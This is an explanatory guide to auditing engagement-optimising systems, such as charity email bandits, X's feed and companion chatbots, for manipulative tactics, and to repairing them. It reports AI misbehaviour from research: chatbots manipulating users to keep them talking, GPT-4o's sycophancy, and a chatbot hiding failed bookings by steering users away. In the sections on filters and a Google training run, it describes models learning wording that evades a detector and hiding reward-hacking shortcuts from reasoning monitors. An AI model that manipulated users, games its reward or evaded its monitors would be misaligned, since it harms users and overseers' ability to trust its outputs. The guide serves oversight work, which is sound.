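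Guilt did not explain the extra messages either, but this may not hold for real users. People are less likely to feel guilty about leaving a chatbot they met 15 minutes ago than one they have talked to every night for a year. The comparison is also flawed because the neutral reply closed the conversation while the others invited an answer. An ordinary question, such as "Shall I ask about your interview tomorrow?", might have kept some people there too, so an auditor repeating the experiment should include a reply like this. De Freitas and colleagues also leave open why the apps reply as they do. The cause could be training on engagement or a developer's instructions.

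Neediness and physical restraint strongly increased people's intention to quit. Withholding information did not, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that relies on cancellations to catch bad tactics might therefore drop physical restraint but keep withholding information, the tactic that holds people longest. However, people gave these ratings after a single invented exchange, and someone who encounters the same tactic every evening may tire of it.

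### What people say they want

Social media companies also learn from responses that may not reflect what people want. Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting whether a user would reply, repost, linger or otherwise engage. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) checked this ranking against users' own opinions. In February 2023, they recruited 806 people in the United States to install a browser extension that saved the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each person. They also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. The participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

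The table shows the differences measured in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers normally vary. A positive number means the tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking scored higher.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the ranking chose, so the audit does not show that engagement ranking fails its users in general. But for political tweets, the ranking picked angrier ones that people wanted less. An auditor who asked only for an overall opinion would have missed this. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the site, which by itself would have looked like satisfaction.

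The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and the audit covered only a few tweets at one point in time. Northwestern University (2026) describes a longer design, with weekly surveys over two months. A feed that made extreme users less prominent reduced exposure to toxic posts, and people still enjoyed the platform.

Later research suggests one way a ranking can treat anger as interest. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 US users of X about their personal values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. On a scale from −1 to 1, people's values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from the accounts they followed. The correlation with what the algorithm promoted from those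 accounts was −0.15. People chose accounts that tended to share their values, but the algorithm tended to favour the posts from those accounts that matched their values least.

Replies may be part of the reason. The posts people liked and reposted fitted their values fairly well, but the posts they replied to fitted much less well, perhaps because people often reply to argue. X gives a predicted reply up to 27 times as much weight as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues caution that nobody has yet tested this explanation in an experiment, and their records of individual likes, reposts and replies cover only 149 people. The pattern was also much stronger for Democrats than for Republicans, whose correlation was slightly positive in a repeat of the study.

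The same mistake can occur in a system that sends text messages and counts any reply as a success, including "Who is this?" and "Leave me alone." The auditor should read a random sample of replies and check how the company's reward scores each kind.

What people say they want is not always good for them, or for anyone else. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's tweets by their survey answers. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side. The share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same. Survey answers can also reflect ideals. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished posts that tend to attract engagement from posts they thought an ideal feed should favour, and some of their answers were about what other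 people should see. A charity's survey should therefore ask supporters about their own inbox, and show them an actual message instead of asking whether they approve of using guilt.

### Asking donors about regret

Regret is harder to interpret, because most people who donate after a guilt message would have donated anyway. Suppose the invented charity writes to its donors a week after the live test and asks whether they wish they had not given. The answers, scaled to 1,000 reminders, are as follows:

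| | Without guilt | With guilt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts | 40 | 46 | 6 |
| Gifts the donor regrets | 2 | 7 | 5 |
| Share of gifts regretted | 5% | 15% | |

The guilt message produced only six extra gifts and five extra regrets, so most of the money it brought in may have come from people who wish they had kept it. The auditor can't be sure of this, because the accusation may also have made people regret gifts they would have made without it. Either way, the auditor learns much more about the tactic by comparing the two groups than by noting that 85% of the donors who received the guilt message were content.

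The donors who answer the survey may not be typical, because a donor who feels cheated may ignore everything else the charity sends. The auditor should compare the reply rates in the two groups and also survey a sample of supporters who didn't give, since they received the same accusation.

### Giving people a way to avoid the message

Surveys rely on what people say. Another approach is to warn them that a request is coming and see whether they avoid it. DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, did this with door-to-door fundraising. According to a radio transcript from WFDD, List sent volunteers into Chicago neighbourhoods to collect for a children's hospital. Households fell into three groups, and AEA RCT Registry's *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* lists their sizes:

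- 3,166 households got no warning
- 3,432 found a flyer on the doorknob giving the exact time of the visit
- 1,070 found a flyer with a box they could tick to say "Do Not Disturb"

A warning would help people who give because they enjoy it make sure they are at home, while people who give because they dislike saying no to someone's face could use it to avoid the visit. Both motives can operate at once, so the experiment shows which one is stronger overall.

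DellaVigna and colleagues report that the flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10% to 25%. Adding the box reduced giving by 30%, mostly by reducing gifts of less than $10. People had apparently made many of these small gifts to end an uncomfortable conversation. A fundraiser who looked only at the unannounced visits would have seen those gifts as generosity.

DellaVigna and colleagues then combined these results with a second field experiment to estimate the discomfort of saying no, which they put at $3.80 for a charity in the same state and $1.40 for one elsewhere. They calculated that the visits left the people who received them worse off on average, even after counting the pleasure that some took in giving.

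Email puts less pressure on people than a stranger on the doorstep. In a summary for Oxford University Press (2012), the researchers expected their results to apply to telephone campaigns and charity auctions, but less so to appeals by post. The method still works for email. The invented charity could tell one random sample of supporters that on Thursday it will write about "a girl who waited for a gift", and another that it will write about "a school that needs desks". Both notices would include a link for skipping Thursday's message. If 12% skip the first appeal and 7% skip the second, some supporters would evidently rather avoid the story about the girl. The notices need to be short and plain, because a notice that makes people feel guilty would distort the result.

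### Putting a price on shame and pride

Some tactics hurt some recipients and please others. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) developed a way to measure in money how people feel when others learn what they did, and used it in experiments on exercise and charitable behaviour. Public recognition encouraged the desired behaviour in every experiment. It also left people who had done well significantly better off and people who had done badly significantly worse off. *Replication Report* reproduced the results of one of the experiments, in which students in a classroom, people in a laboratory and people online did a task requiring effort. It found only two minor problems.

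An average can hide such a split. Suppose 90 of the 100 people who receive a letter like Michigan's Neighbors letter are proud of their voting record and would each pay $1 to have it seen. The other ten would each pay $5 to keep theirs private. The net gain is $90 − $50 = $40, or an average of 40 cents per recipient, even though ten people each lose $5. The auditor should report the losses separately and check whether they fall on people who were already vulnerable.

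To estimate such prices for the charity's messages, the auditor could offer paid volunteers a choice between a month of the guilt reminders with a small extra payment and a month of the gentle ones without it. The size of the extra payment would vary at random between volunteers. If half of those offered €2 choose the guilt reminders, the typical volunteer needs roughly €2 in compensation. Volunteers have to receive the option they choose, because people answer more carefully when they will have to live with the result.

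### Reminders that raise both gifts and unsubscribes

Unsubscribes are the easiest of these measures to collect, since companies usually record them already. Damgaard and Gravert used them to estimate how much ordinary reminders burden recipients in *The hidden costs of nudging* (2016). Working with the Danish charity DanChurchAid, they emailed 17,391 people who had donated before. A random half also got a reminder a week later, unless they had already given or unsubscribed.

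| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Donated | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The reminder brought in 16 more gifts and lost 132 more subscribers, or about eight subscribers for each gift. The increase in unsubscribes is far too large to be chance. The increase in gifts is less certain, with a p-value of 0.066, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

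A second experiment with about 43,500 people tested why people unsubscribe. When the charity told a random third of them that it would send only one email in the next three months, the unsubscribe rate was 0.30%, compared with 0.49% for those who expected the usual monthly email. Donations did not change. People evidently unsubscribe partly to avoid future emails.

Damgaard and Gravert used unsubscribe rates to estimate the annoyance of each email in money. In their model, a subscriber stays on the list because a future email might arrive on a day when they feel generous, and leaves when the annoyance they expect outweighs that chance. The researchers estimated from past donations how often people feel generous, then calculated how annoying each email would have to be to produce the unsubscribe rate they had observed. For someone who plans a year ahead, the annoyance came to 12.95 Danish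 kroner ($2.35) per email.

In a typical month, 1.53% of recipients donate, and the model values their satisfaction at 723 kroner each after subtracting the annoyance. Everyone else just loses 12.95. The average effect on a recipient is therefore

0.0153 × 723 − 0.9847 × 12.95 ≈ −1.69 kroner.

The charity raises 1.38 kroner per email immediately and loses about 0.38 in future gifts from people who unsubscribe, at a 10% annual discount rate. Its net gain of 1.00 krone is smaller than the recipient's loss of 1.69. This comparison leaves out the benefit to the people the charity helps, which could easily be worth more than either figure. *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, the researchers' later account in Behavioral Scientist, puts the loss in future gifts at a third of what the appeal had gained.

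The price of $2.35 is less certain than it looks. The model assumes that an email annoys everyone equally and that people differ only in how generous they feel, but many of those who stay probably delete it almost without noticing. The estimate of lost future gifts is also too imprecise to rule out zero loss.

Unsubscribes can also understate annoyance. In the second experiment, 222 people clicked the unsubscribe link but only 167 completed the process, which included a question about their reasons. The rate also falls as a list gets older, because the people who most dislike the emails leave early. The auditor should look at new subscribers separately, since a low overall rate may mean either that the messages are gentle or that the people who objected have already left.

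DanChurchAid's reminder repeated an earlier request, so these harms come from receiving an extra email, not from guilt. Only a live test like the invented charity's can isolate the effect of guilt.

### When the objective includes keeping subscribers

A retention measure may not solve the problem, though many managers would expect it to. If guilt drives supporters away, the software can count each departure as a loss and learn to stop using guilt. Whether it does depends on how large those losses are compared with the gains from extra responses.

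Suppose the live test finds that guilt brings six more gifts and six more unsubscribes per 1,000 reminders. Each person who unsubscribes would otherwise have received 12 more reminders and given in response to 4% of them, so each unsubscribe means 12 × 0.04 = 0.48 fewer gifts.

| Per 1,000 reminders | Without guilt | With guilt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts now | 40 | 46 | +6 |
| Unsubscribes | 4 | 10 | +6 |
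| Future gifts lost | 1.9 | 4.8 | +2.9 |
| Gifts after subtracting the loss | 38.1 | 41.2 | +3.1 |

The charity still gains about three gifts. If its engineers changed the bandit's reward to 1 for a gift and −0.48 for an unsubscribe, the bandit would still select the guilt version. The two versions would break even only if each person who left would have received 25 more reminders. At DanChurchAid, people who unsubscribed had already been giving less often than those who stayed. If the same is true here and they would have answered only 2% of future reminders, the break-even point rises to 50 reminders.

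Over a month, the charity's 610,000 guilt reminders would bring in about 3,660 extra gifts and drive away 3,660 extra people, whose departure would later lose the charity about 1,760 gifts. A finance director could reasonably conclude from those figures that the guilt reminders are profitable. Adding retention to the objective may not remove the tactic, because retention measures only what the organisation loses when someone leaves.

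At least 944 of every 1,000 people who get a guilt reminder neither donate nor unsubscribe. The new reward counts all of them as unaffected, including anyone who feels accused for the rest of the evening. For companion chatbots, rewarding retention could even make matters worse. If withholding information keeps people talking and doesn't make them want to quit, an objective that rewards both conversation and retention won't discourage the tactic.

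The other measures can change the result. Suppose the volunteers' choices imply that the average supporter would pay 10 cents to get the gentle reminder instead of the guilt one. For 1,000 reminders that is €100, while the three extra gifts, at €20 each, bring in about €62. The guilt reminder then costs supporters more than it raises. The charity might answer that €62 does more good at a school than €100 does for its supporters, and it could be right. But it would have to defend imposing that cost on them, which it never had to do when it looked only at the donation rate.

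## Repairing the policy and checking that the repair held

If the charity can't justify the harm its guilt reminders do to supporters, it has to change the policy. The auditor's report should list the changes managers need to make and include figures for the next auditor to compare against.

### Writing up a finding

Each finding includes the tactic, its share of messages, who receives it, its effect on response and the harm it does to recipients, with a separate level of confidence for each. One overall rating would mislead, because the send log gives the tactic's share almost exactly while a survey about regret leaves a lot of doubt. A single rating would also let managers who distrust the survey dismiss the log.

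A model finding for the invented charity, after it has switched to a contextual bandit, might begin: "Guilt appears in 61% of our reminders, and mostly reaches people who have stopped giving. For each extra gift it brings in, about one supporter unsubscribes." The evidence follows:

| Part of the finding | Result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Guilt, in templates 4, 7 and 11 | High: all the labellers agreed on all three |
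| Share of messages | 61%, compared with 25% under random choice | High: the log covers every reminder |
| Who receives it | 86% of reminders to former donors use guilt, and 36% of those to current donors | High: the recipient test also points to past gifts, not age |
| Effect on response | 4.6% donate with guilt and 4.0% without it, a gain of 0.2 to 1.0 points | Moderate: one live test, with 35,800 supporters |
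| Cost to recipients | 6 more unsubscribes per 1,000 reminders (4 to 8), and 5 more regretted gifts | High for unsubscribes, low for regret, because many donors ignored the survey |

The auditor attaches the text of the three templates, the dates, and the versions of the policy, reward and codebook, so that someone else can repeat the work. The finding should explain that staff wrote the templates and the software learned to favour them, without guessing at motives.

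### Five repairs and their costs

The figures below assume that guilt raises the donation rate by 0.6 percentage points for everyone.

| Repair | Cost to the charity | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the guilt templates | About 3,660 donations a month | The software turns to the next most effective tactic |
| Cap guilt at 25% of reminders | About 2,160 donations a month | A few supporters receive the whole allowance |
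| Add a penalty or constraint | Depends on its size | A small penalty changes nothing |
| Change the reward | Surveys and slower learning | The new reward favours a different tactic |
| Require human approval | Staff time | Reviewers give way to good figures |

Removing templates is the simplest repair, but it doesn't change the objective. Suppose one of the other nine templates offers to double gifts "only until midnight" when the offer runs all month, and it does better than the other eight. The bandit will then use it for most of the reminders that used to appeal to guilt. The charity should therefore check the remaining templates against the whole codebook before it removes any.

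A cap on the overall share of guilt reminders doesn't limit how many each person receives. Former donors who once gave after template 7 receive 20% of all reminders, so a contextual bandit could use guilt in every message to them and stay under a cap of 25%. A limit for each person, such as one guilt reminder every three months, prevents this.

A penalty lowers the reward whenever a message uses the tactic. With a bandit, it has almost no effect until it is large enough to make another message score higher. If the charity subtracts 0.005 of a donation from each guilt reminder, the average reward for those reminders is still 0.041, against 0.040 for the rest, and the software will go on choosing them. If it subtracts 0.007, the average falls to 0.039 and the software will favour the other reminders.

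A penalty on guilt appeals can also remove them for the wrong people. Suppose guilt raises the donation rate by 0.2 percentage points among current donors and 1.0 percentage point among former donors. A penalty of 0.7 percentage points would then remove guilt from messages to current donors, who hardly respond to it, but leave it in messages to former donors, who are more easily swayed by it.

A constraint avoids this because a message must pass a test before it can compete for responses, and no gain in donations can make up for failing. Han and colleagues suggest a constraint for the Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye too often. A reply would be rewarded for being likely to get a heart only if it also scored well on helpfulness. A goodbye at the natural end of a conversation would pass, but one in reply to gibberish should not. They left the idea for later work. In their live test,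 the lower weight on hearts avoided the repeated goodbyes, though "bye" still became more common.

Changing the reward addresses the cause more directly, but the obvious improvements may not be enough. If the charity counted only gifts that donors don't regret, reminders that use guilt would still score higher, with 39 such gifts per 1,000 reminders compared with 38 without guilt. They score lower only if the charity also subtracts the future gifts it loses through unsubscribes, which brings the totals to 34.2 with guilt and 36.1 without. The software could then exploit the survey that measures regret. If the charity treats a missing answer as "no regret", for instance, a message that appeals to people who never answer surveys will look better than it is.

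Cleaning a reward model's training data may not help much either. Users seldom give hearts to replies that refuse a request, even when refusing is right, so Han and colleagues filtered such cases out of the data. The reward model's bias against refusals shrank only slightly.

Human approval is practical only for a small library of templates, and reviewers need the authority to overrule a good test result. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because it had no launch test for sycophancy, its other tests looked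 good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it.

OpenAI first changed the model's instructions as a stopgap, then began restoring the previous version four days after the release started. It believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good. OpenAI could reverse the release quickly because it still had the earlier model, which is a reason for the charity to keep its old policies too.

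### How a filter can hide a tactic

Penalties, constraints and caps all need something that recognises the tactic. Suppose the charity uses a language model to write its reminders and another to detect guilt, and subtracts 0.01 of a donation each time the detector flags a message. The invented figures show what the writing model would learn:

| Message | Donation rate | Chance of a flag | Average reward |
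|---|---|---|---|
| "She waited for your gift. It never came." | 4.6% | 95% | 0.0365 |
| "We kept her chair empty." | 4.5% | 20% | 0.0430 |
| A plain request | 4.0% | 0% | 0.0400 |

Training favours the line about the chair because it is nearly as effective as the accusation and usually escapes the penalty. The model can learn this without any information about the detector. Blocking flagged messages outright has a similar effect, since only messages that are delivered can bring in a donation.

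If 61% of reminders still used guilt, but all of them now did so through the wording about the chair, the share the detector flagged would fall from 58% to 12%. Baum (2026) argues more generally in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* that training against an imperfect monitor can favour the violations it misses, and that more training can improve evasion.

### Safety data and model judges

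Williams and colleagues tried two repairs on the simulated chatbots that had learned to single out users who were easy to manipulate. One was to mix examples of safe and unsafe replies from two public datasets into every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only slightly. But scores on the standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language improved, so a company that relied on those tests would have thought the repair had worked.

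The other repair was a filter. GPT-4o mini judged each conversation, and the researchers kept the ones it considered harmful from serving as good examples, whatever rating the simulated user had given. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behaviour
- a written set of principles to judge by
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 removed
- the general instruction again, but with the removed conversations used as examples of what not to do

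The filters often reduced harm, but none was clearly best, and the benefits of the harm score and the bad examples were not additive when the two were combined. In therapy conversations and political questions, the judge removed most of the obvious harm, but the chatbot could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline conversations that remained.

The filter backfired when the chatbot was helping users make bookings. It stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to steer people away from booking. A traveller discovers a false confirmation on reaching the hotel, but someone talked out of a trip may never learn that the booking tool failed. The researchers expected the filter to work here because the judge had access to the failed attempts and its instructions classed hiding an error as deception. The judge still missed much of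 the subtler steering, as it did when users asked for advice about risky behaviour.

A stronger judge might catch more, but the results are still a good reason to check for both the old tactic and new ones after a repair.

### An accidental penalty at Google

Something similar happened with a language model. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of *reward hacking*, which means earning a reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

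Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from a run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. Terms linked to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause.

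Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen an improvement while the problem grew. Marketing messages have no written reasoning of this kind, but the charity's guilt detector can mislead in the same way once its results feed into training. The auditor therefore needs a second detector whose results never feed into training.

### Repairs under court supervision

Meta's advert system shows what can happen when the reviewer checks only the number the company agreed to improve. The 2022 settlement required Meta to bring the mix of people who saw each housing advert closer to the mix of people eligible to see it. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, court oversight and regular reviews were to last until 27 June 2026.

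The official reviewer was the consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and the department accepted. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* explains that Meta also pays the firm and sends it summary data every four months. Guidehouse recalculates the agreed measures from this data, but it runs no test adverts and receives no information about costs.

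*External Evaluation* compared pairs of identical adverts, one with the repair and one without. The repair brought the audiences closer to the target, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. Splitting an advertiser's budget between groups reached more people in every group than Meta's method did, and at a lower cost. A review of the agreed measures alone would have missed all of this.

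A newer settlement gives the auditor more evidence to work with. In August 2026, Meta settled a case in which 51 attorneys general accused it of using features that drive compulsive use by children and teenagers, according to the California Attorney General's Office. Among other changes, Meta must stop sending minors push notifications between 8 a.m. and 3 p.m. on weekdays during the school year. The Oregon Department of Justice says that an independent auditor and the states will check whether Meta makes the changes and whether they work as intended. The auditor can examine company data and systems and speak to staff, and the public will get summaries of the findings, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) and JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

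Meta has six months from late August to change its products, so it is too early to judge the results. The US privacy group EPIC calls the terms an improvement but objects that they leave the root cause of the harm in place. The school-hours rule limits when notifications arrive, but software that still learned from responses could send the same guilt-inducing message after school. EPIC also says the auditing lasts five years, while JURIST reports that most of Meta's duties last ten, so the last five years may go unaudited.

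### Auditing again

The invented charity's auditor should return about a month after the repair and again a few months later, because a bandit needs time to find a replacement for guilt. The second audit goes as follows:

1. Run the old and new policies on the same records, and have labellers apply the codebook to both sets of messages in random order.
2. Use a detector that played no part in the repair. People who have never seen the repair's detector are best, and another language model with different instructions can help them. Engineers should get only the totals, since they could use labels for individual messages in training.
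3. Repeat the open search for tactics. An autoencoder trained on the differences between the old and new messages can show what has taken guilt's place.
4. Keep sending some messages at random, and recalculate the amplification ratios. If the false midnight offer is now one of nine templates but makes up 45% of reminders, its ratio is about 4.
5. Repeat the recipient test, since guilt can become rarer overall while a small group receives as much as ever.
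6. Compare unsubscribes, complaints and regret with the figures in the original finding.

The auditor can also check the repair without a detector, by counting unsubscribes. Under the old policy, the charity lost about 7,660 subscribers a month, at a rate of 10 per 1,000 guilt reminders and 4 per 1,000 others. If no reminders used guilt, it should lose about 4,000. If it still loses 7,000, the software has probably found another tactic that people dislike, even if the detectors find nothing. Before concluding this, the auditor should rule out other causes, such as a news story about the charity.

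Some events should trigger a new audit without waiting for the next scheduled one:

- new templates, a new writing model or new instructions for it
- a change to the reward, including the period in which a response counts
- new information about recipients that the policy can use
- a rise in unsubscribes or complaints
- a growing gap between the repair's detector and the auditor's
- a sudden gain in response

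Random traffic helps to explain a sudden gain. Suppose the share of reminders that lead to a donation rises from 4.0% to 4.3% in December. If the randomly chosen reminders improve by the same amount, people are probably giving more because of the season. If the random ones stay at 4.0% and the gain is too large to be chance, the software has learned to send something more effective. That may only be a better photograph, but somebody should read the messages behind the gain before the charity sends another million.
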